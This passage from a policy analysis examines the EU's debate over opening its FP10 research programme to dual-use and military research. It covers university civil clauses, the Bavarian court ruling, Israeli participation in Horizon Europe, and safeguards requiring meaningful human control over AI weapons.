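Dual-use projects could also gain an advantage when experts score proposals. Jan Palmowski, secretary-general of The Guild, told University World News that his organisation would oppose extra points for dual-use research. The Commission's draft, which CESAER (2026) reproduced alongside its own amendments, contains no such bonus. It keeps three criteria: excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of implementation. Only excellence would count for the European Research Council's frontier research and for training grants. In the rest of the programme, the Commission could still favour military usefulness by how it defines "impact" in individual calls.

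The seven associations proposed their own financial limits, which would cap the EIC Accelerator at one third of the EIC's budget and apply FP10's rules to any FP10 money that goes to projects under other programmes. These limits would protect early-stage research from several competing priorities, including defence.

### Civil clauses and the objection to military research itself

Some people think that universities should have no part in military research, a view Rees calls the "clean hands" position. Budget limits do not address their objection. Defenders of the position say that universities can study weapons without building them, and that this distance leaves scholars free to criticise. They also point to past militarised universities that lost their independence.

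Some institutions have formal rules that keep their research civilian. The founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, bars it from work for military requirements, and some German and Spanish universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. In 2024 LERU put the number in Germany at 70 out of 423 universities, or about one in six, while SIPRI wrote in 2026 that a majority of German universities had one. LERU's figure is more credible because it is a specific count, though the 423 probably includes universities of applied sciences. Several German universities have since reconsidered or dropped their clauses under political pressure.

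A university with a civil clause can now join a Horizon Europe project knowing that the project's purpose must be civil. If FP10 also accepts military aims, the university will have to check each project, and its partners may have to negotiate before they can apply. In the smoke-detection example, the university could help build the detector for the fire service but might have to leave if the drone manufacturer added a version for an army. The Commission answers that no project would need a military aim. These universities could then still take part, provided they can tell early enough which projects have one. LERU therefore wants the Commission to label calls in which military relevance is an option.

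A dispute in Bavaria showed how far governments may override such objections. A state law of July 2024 obliged universities to cooperate with the German armed forces. Some 200 claimants, including the education union GEW, challenged it, and in March 2026 the state's constitutional court struck down this obligation. According to GEW's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026), the judges found that it violated academic freedom. But SIPRI reports that the court also held that Bavaria could prohibit civil clauses. Bavarian universities can therefore refuse a particular military project but cannot rule out all such projects in advance.

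Supporters of the Bavarian law also appealed to academic freedom. Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024), an extract from the state parliament's debate, records a speaker arguing that a university with a civil clause restricts its own freedom to research in every direction. The law's opponents are defending a university's right to decide what it stands for, while its supporters are defending individual researchers, such as a computer scientist whom a clause may stop from accepting a defence grant.

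Even universities that do some defence work worry about making it normal. LERU warned that military projects could expose all of Horizon Europe to criticism from people who oppose them, and make partners outside Europe less willing to cooperate. The Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes, told the Commission that normalising military research could undermine trust in science. Neither offered evidence of these harms in countries where universities already do military research.

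The moral objection is hard to turn into a rule for AI. Research on autonomous systems can contribute to driverless cars, hospital robots and weapons guidance. A university that wants to ban military research must either guess how others will use the results or ban much civil research too. Rees also describes a "critical engagement" position, whose supporters say that someone will do military research anyway and that universities should bring ethical scrutiny to it. They might see a duty to work on checking how autonomous systems behave, which defenders of clean hands would regard as complicity.

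SIPRI raises a more specific concern, that military technology has more ways to reach the wrong users as more research groups work on it. Facial recognition and AI-based computer vision have already caused concern because security forces could use them to violate human rights. The civilian-only rule gives little protection against this, since police work counts as civilian and applicants have to declare only the uses they intend. LERU's proposed ethics check would go further, because reviewers would assess the risk of military misuse even when the researchers intended a civilian use.

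## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence on AI shows

Both sides accept that AI moves easily between civil and military use. They disagree about whether the civilian-only rule works for AI, how much it holds back European technology, and what would limit military uses of AI if lawmakers dropped the rule.

### Whether intended use is a workable test for AI

The Commission's test depends on what applicants intend, but other people can reuse an AI model for other purposes. A vision model that has learned to recognise edges, textures and shapes in ordinary photographs keeps most of its usefulness when another team retrains it on a much smaller set of pictures of armoured vehicles. If the model is public, the second team doesn't need the first team's help. It still needs military pictures, hardware that survives in the field and a long programme of testing, so the civil model saves it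 only part of the work.

Finabel (2025), a centre that helps European land forces work together, argues that AI has made the division between civilian and military technologies less useful. It suggests that "omni-use" may be a better term than "dual-use". This criticism applies only partly to Article 7(1), which sorts projects by purpose, but the article does not control what others later do with a model.

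Israeli organisations can join Horizon Europe on terms equivalent to those for EU organisations. In January 2025 five MEPs from The Left group complained that the programme was still funding Israeli defence companies (Clausen, Kyllönen and colleagues, 2025, *Horizon Europe funds allocated to Israeli activities*). They said Israel Aerospace Industries, the country's largest aerospace and defence company, had received money for dual-use projects.

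The Commission maintained that the programme was civil. On 10 February, in a written answer to another question, Zaharieva (2025) said all Horizon Europe activities must focus exclusively on civil applications. The Commission monitors how projects use EU money and whether they meet their contracts, and it can recover funds or end an organisation's participation. She added that excluding participants solely because of their nationality would be discrimination.

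On 28 July 2025 the Commission proposed barring Israeli companies from new support under the EIC Accelerator. In its announcement, the Commission described the Accelerator as backing technologies with potential dual-use applications, such as cybersecurity, drones and AI. Marc Botenga, a Belgian MEP from The Left group, said the Commission's reasons conflicted with its assurance that all Horizon work was civil.

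Legally, the two statements are compatible, because a project with a civil purpose may have dual-use potential. The formal text, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the partial suspension of the Agreement* (2025), does not mention dual-use technology. Its legal ground is Israel's breach of the human rights clause in its association agreement with the EU. The Commission considered the Accelerator a proportionate target because the suspension would leave other research cooperation intact and the Accelerator supports technology likely to reach the market soon. The Commission did not accuse any Israeli project of breaking the civilian-only rule, and existing grants would have continued.

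The Commission did not explain why closeness to the market mattered in a response to human rights violations. One plausible reason is that an army can adopt a nearly finished product more easily than an early research result. If so, the Commission was considering how soon an army could use the technology, which the intended-use test does not consider.

The suspension never took effect, because Germany and some other EU countries opposed it, according to COGERIL's *Israeli participation in Horizon Europe halved between 2021 and 2025*, which draws on a Science|Business analysis. The share of new projects with an Israeli partner fell anyway, from 5.4% in 2022 to 2.5% in 2025. University boycotts may explain part of the fall, but the war also disrupted Israeli science, and British and Swiss researchers were competing for grants again after their countries rejoined the programme.

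Campaigners also sent the Commission a list of projects they considered military. Zaharieva replied that all of them had gone through ethics screening and that the evaluators had found no activity beyond the civil focus, according to AURDIP (2025), a French association of academics that campaigns on international law in Palestine. When evaluators judge a proposal's plans, they cannot know what a company will do with the results years later.

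Journalists have found many defence companies among Horizon Europe's participants. Middle East Eye's *Israel's arms manufacturers benefit from EU funding for cutting edge civilian research* (2026) reports that Israeli arms manufacturers and other defence firms received millions of euros from the programme and its predecessor, despite what it describes as a ban on military and dual-use research. The ban covers only military research, so the payments alone do not show that anyone broke the rules.

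Maggiore, Maltepioti, Lázaro and several other reporters investigated universities that had announced they would suspend ties with Israeli institutions (*Revealed*, 2026). They found that 34 of these universities were taking part in 38 new Horizon projects with Israeli organisations that had defence links or capabilities. Six of the projects appeared to involve technology with dual-use potential.

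The reporters' main example, PROACTIF, resembles the smoke-detection project. PROACTIF will develop unmanned vehicles for a system that sends robots to incidents in the air, on the ground and on water. The partners include the University of Granada, the European defence companies Leonardo and Safran, and the chip company Mellanox, whose technology Israel Aerospace Industries has used. Nvidia now owns Mellanox, so the university no longer regards it as Israeli, but the Horizon database still lists it as such. Under the Commission's guidance, these partners do not make the project ineligible as long as their work in it is civil.

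These investigations document defence companies as partners in Horizon projects, and technology that an army could use. They are good evidence that the rule does not keep defence companies out of the programme. The evidence that those companies turn its results into weapons is weak, because the investigations do not trace an AI result from a Horizon project into a particular weapon.

The Left group wanted the Commission to refuse all funding for dual-use research, a stricter rule than the present one. According to AURDIP's *EU-Israel scientific collaborations face criticism over potential military use*, Ehler replied that excluding every technology with a possible military use, and every organisation with ties to an army, would "significantly limit civilian research in Europe". His objection is particularly strong for AI, because banning every method an army might use would exclude most work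 on computer vision, navigation and language.

Researchers could measure how often civil AI is later used in defence. The EU publishes the participants in both Horizon Europe and the EDF, so a study could take a sample of completed AI projects and look for the same teams, software or patents in later defence work. Public models would be harder to track, because an army can download one without a contract. Even a high rate would not settle the argument, because supporters of opening the programme would see it as evidence that the division is artificial, while LERU could cite it to support its proposed check for military misuse.

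Draft rules for FP10 would make the participation of countries outside the EU conditional on respect for human rights, international law and the Genocide Convention, according to *‘BDS’s biggest victory ever’* (Eichner, 2026). Israeli diplomats were trying to have the clause amended or removed before Parliament voted. The clause would allow the EU to exclude a country even if all its projects were civil, but it would not affect military reuse of AI by companies inside the EU.

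### Whether the separation holds back European technology

Supporters of opening the programme also argue that Europe loses technology because it funds civil and defence research separately. A study for STOA, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, offers new evidence on this. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) describes the findings, which the researchers presented in November 2026.

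A team from the consultancy Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services assessed the civilian and military potential of seven groups of emerging technologies, including AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology, over the next 10 to 15 years. They found that Europe tends to produce knowledge that other countries turn into products. In quantum technology, for example, Europe has one of the highest concentrations of researchers and publications but only around 10% of patents, compared with about 49% for the United States.

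The researchers concluded that the EU's next seven-year budget, including the ECF, should give priority to developing dual-use technologies and bringing them to market. The obstacles they found were mostly institutional and economic. Asked to name one, co-author Nadine Whelpton chose "risk capital at the scale-up stage".

That is a good argument for equity investment and a weaker one for opening research grants. A company at this stage already has a technology and needs money to produce and sell it. A research grant that it has to share with universities and other partners will not pay for that, whereas the EIC invests directly in the company through its defence call.

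The same problem affects industries with large civilian markets. Whelpton said that European biotech firms often move to the United States or China to grow, and that Europe depends on foreign factories for microchips even though it has ASML, a leading maker of chip-making machines. A rule against military research is unlikely to be the main reason a biotech firm moves abroad. The United States differs from Europe in many other ways, including the supply of private capital, so the gap in quantum patents also does not show how much harm the civilian-only rule does.

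The European Commission has counted more than 230 defence-technology start-ups founded in Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nearly all of them were founded before the Defence Mini-Omnibus created exceptions to the civilian-only rule. The rule therefore did not stop people from starting defence companies, though it may have limited how many had access to good research.

There is still a case for opening some Horizon Europe grants to defence research. A research team that expects an army to be a customer can design for secure communications and radio jamming from the start, which may be cheaper than rebuilding a civil product later. A company with only civil grants may also lack military contacts, and so may struggle to qualify for the EIC defence call. Applicants must show that they can work with Europe's defence innovation networks, for example through EDF or NATO programmes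 or letters of intent from customers, according to the European Innovation Council. However, companies can also gain this experience through the EDF, so this argument supports better access to defence funding as much as a change to Horizon Europe.

In *Towards an ambitious FP10*, a report from the think tank CEPS, Dell'Aquila, Kunze and colleagues (2025) suggested a compromise that would divide much of the programme into one part for industrial competitiveness and another for global problems such as health. Dual-use funding would be easier in the first, while the second would stay open to partners far beyond Europe. The plan resembles the Commission's option 2 and would put dual-use money closer to the companies that might sell the results. It would be hard to apply to general AI methods, which could fit in either part. The report also mentions critics who think more public research money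 would not solve Europe's real problem, the lack of private investment in research and development.

Two kinds of evidence would help settle the matter. One is a count of good proposals that evaluators rejected, or that teams never submitted, because they had both civil and military aims. The other is a comparison of similar companies with and without the new support. The EIC gives a quality label, the Sovereignty Seal, to companies that pass its evaluation but receive no funding because the budget has run out. The Commission could compare their later growth with that of the companies it funds.

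According to the European Union, EU lawmakers asked the Commission to collect suitable data as part of its monitoring. But the 2026 defence call will fund only a few companies, and the label is meant to help the others find money elsewhere, so the first results will provide little evidence about cause and effect. They will also concern equity investment in individual companies, so they cannot show whether dual-use research grants to universities would work.

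### Which safeguards would follow the money

The EU's defence programmes have more explicit rules on AI weapons than its civil research programme does. Under the EDF's regulation, each consortium assesses the ethics of its own proposal. The Commission then screens all proposals with the help of independent experts, including specialists in defence ethics. It examines serious cases more closely before it signs a grant, and it can reject or end a project that is ethically unacceptable.

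The same regulation bars funding for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack targets in strikes against people. The fund may still support early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

The European Innovation Council's defence call has a similar condition. Applicants must respect international humanitarian law, and AI functions related to weapon systems must not make meaningful human control impossible. This wording is broader in one respect, because it refers to AI functions and is not limited to lethal strikes against people. It could therefore cover a targeting program that a company develops separately from the weapon. The EDF's exclusion applies to the development of the weapon itself, so its effect on research into a component such as a vision model is less clear.

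Both conditions require only the possibility of control, and neither the EDF's regulation nor the EIC's FAQs define "meaningful". A soldier who examines and approves every target clearly has meaningful control, but an operator with three seconds to reject a target chosen by a drone swarm may not. Reviewers could agree on every technical fact about the swarm and still disagree on whether the operator's control is meaningful.

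Horizon Europe also uses self-assessments and ethics screening. Its reviewers consider issues such as privacy, discrimination and AI that replaces human decisions. The programme's regulation has no separate rule on human control of weapons because the civilian-only rule excludes weapons research. If lawmakers remove that rule without replacing it, Horizon Europe will lose its main safeguard against funding autonomous weapons.

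The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would not fill that gap. It exempts AI systems that organisations market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the army's own use remains exempt. The Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so the funder's conditions matter more during a research project.

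The table applies these rules to three versions of the smoke-detection drone.

| Customers for the drone | Possible EU funding today | Condition on human control of weapons | AI Act once the drone is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire services | Horizon Europe | None, because weapons research is ineligible | Applies |
| Fire services and an army | EIC Accelerator, if a single company applies | No specific condition in the EIC's FAQs | Applies to the company's product, but not to the army's use |
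| An army only | EDF | Yes, if the project develops a lethal autonomous weapon | Does not apply |

The dual-use version has the weakest protection. The EIC describes its human-control condition as an additional requirement for the defence call, so under that wording a company applying to the ordinary Accelerator with a dual-use drone would not face it. This will not matter for most such projects, since a rescue drone is not a weapon, but it would matter if the company also planned a version that chose targets for an army.

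The EIC's condition also has a weak legal basis. The articles of the Defence Mini-Omnibus that opened the Accelerator to defence do not mention human control. The condition is a requirement of the call, so the Commission could change it in a later call without a vote in Parliament. The EIC may also add safeguards to its investment agreements, but its examples concern ownership, governance, intellectual property, the location of activities and supply chains. These safeguards protect European control of the technology rather than human control over how armies use it.

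Separate defence funding still leaves some risks. Middle East Eye argued that Israel could gain access to EU military research through Intracom, a Greek company majority-owned by Israel Aerospace Industries. The EDF requires foreign-controlled companies to give guarantees against such access, so the risk depends on how well national authorities check and enforce those guarantees.

A dual-use AI project in FP10 would have to follow the programme's ethics rules and the conditions of its call. EU export law would apply if the work involved controlled items, and the AI Act would apply to any civilian product. The Council's proposed article on research security is meant to keep technology away from the wrong people, and would not set how much control a soldier must have over a weapon.

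The negotiators have not settled what "dual-use by design" means. They have also not settled whether a condition on human control would cover a general AI model or only a project that connects the model to a weapon. If it covered only such projects, a university could train a target-recognition model under FP10 and leave the question of control to whoever built the weapon.

The ECF law would repeal the EDF's regulation, as the title of Ehler and Nica's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) shows. The EDF's existing ban on funding lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control will therefore continue after 2027 only if lawmakers include it in the new law. If they want the same limit for dual-use research, they will have to include it in the FP10 regulation as well or rely on the Commission to add it to each relevant call.
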